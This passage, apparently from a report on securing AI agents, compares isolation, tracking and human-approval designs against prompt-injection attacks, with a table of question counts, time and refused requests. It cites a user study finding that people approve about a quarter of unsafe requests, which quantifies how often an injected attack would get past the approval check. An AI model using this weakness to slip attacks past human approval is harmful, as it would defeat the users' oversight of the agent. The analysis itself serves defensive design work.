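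With approval, Alice can in principle get all 100 requests done under either design. Isolation reduces the questions from 52 to 32. If the finance department certifies the invoice program and 12 of the 15 invoices match their orders, 20 questions remain.

Those questions take time, and people get some of them wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers with the clearest display took about 33 seconds per decision and approved 85.8% of harmless requests. If Alice did the same, the effects would be roughly these:

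| Design | Questions | Time | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative tracking with approval | 52 | 29 minutes | 7 |
| Isolation with approval | 32 | 18 minutes | 5 |
| Isolation, approval and a certified invoice program | 20 | 11 minutes | 3 |

The same volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. An attack that led to one of Alice's questions would therefore have about a one in four chance of getting through, whereas a monitor without approvals would have stopped it.

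The totals depend heavily on the mix of requests. In AgentDyn, 30% of requests are fully specified, 50% leave details open, and 20% leave the action open. If every open detail and action needed approval, isolation would finish 30 out of 100 requests without approval, and the other 70 would each require a question to the user. A company can find its own mix by sorting the requests in a week of its agent's logs into the five groups before it chooses a design.
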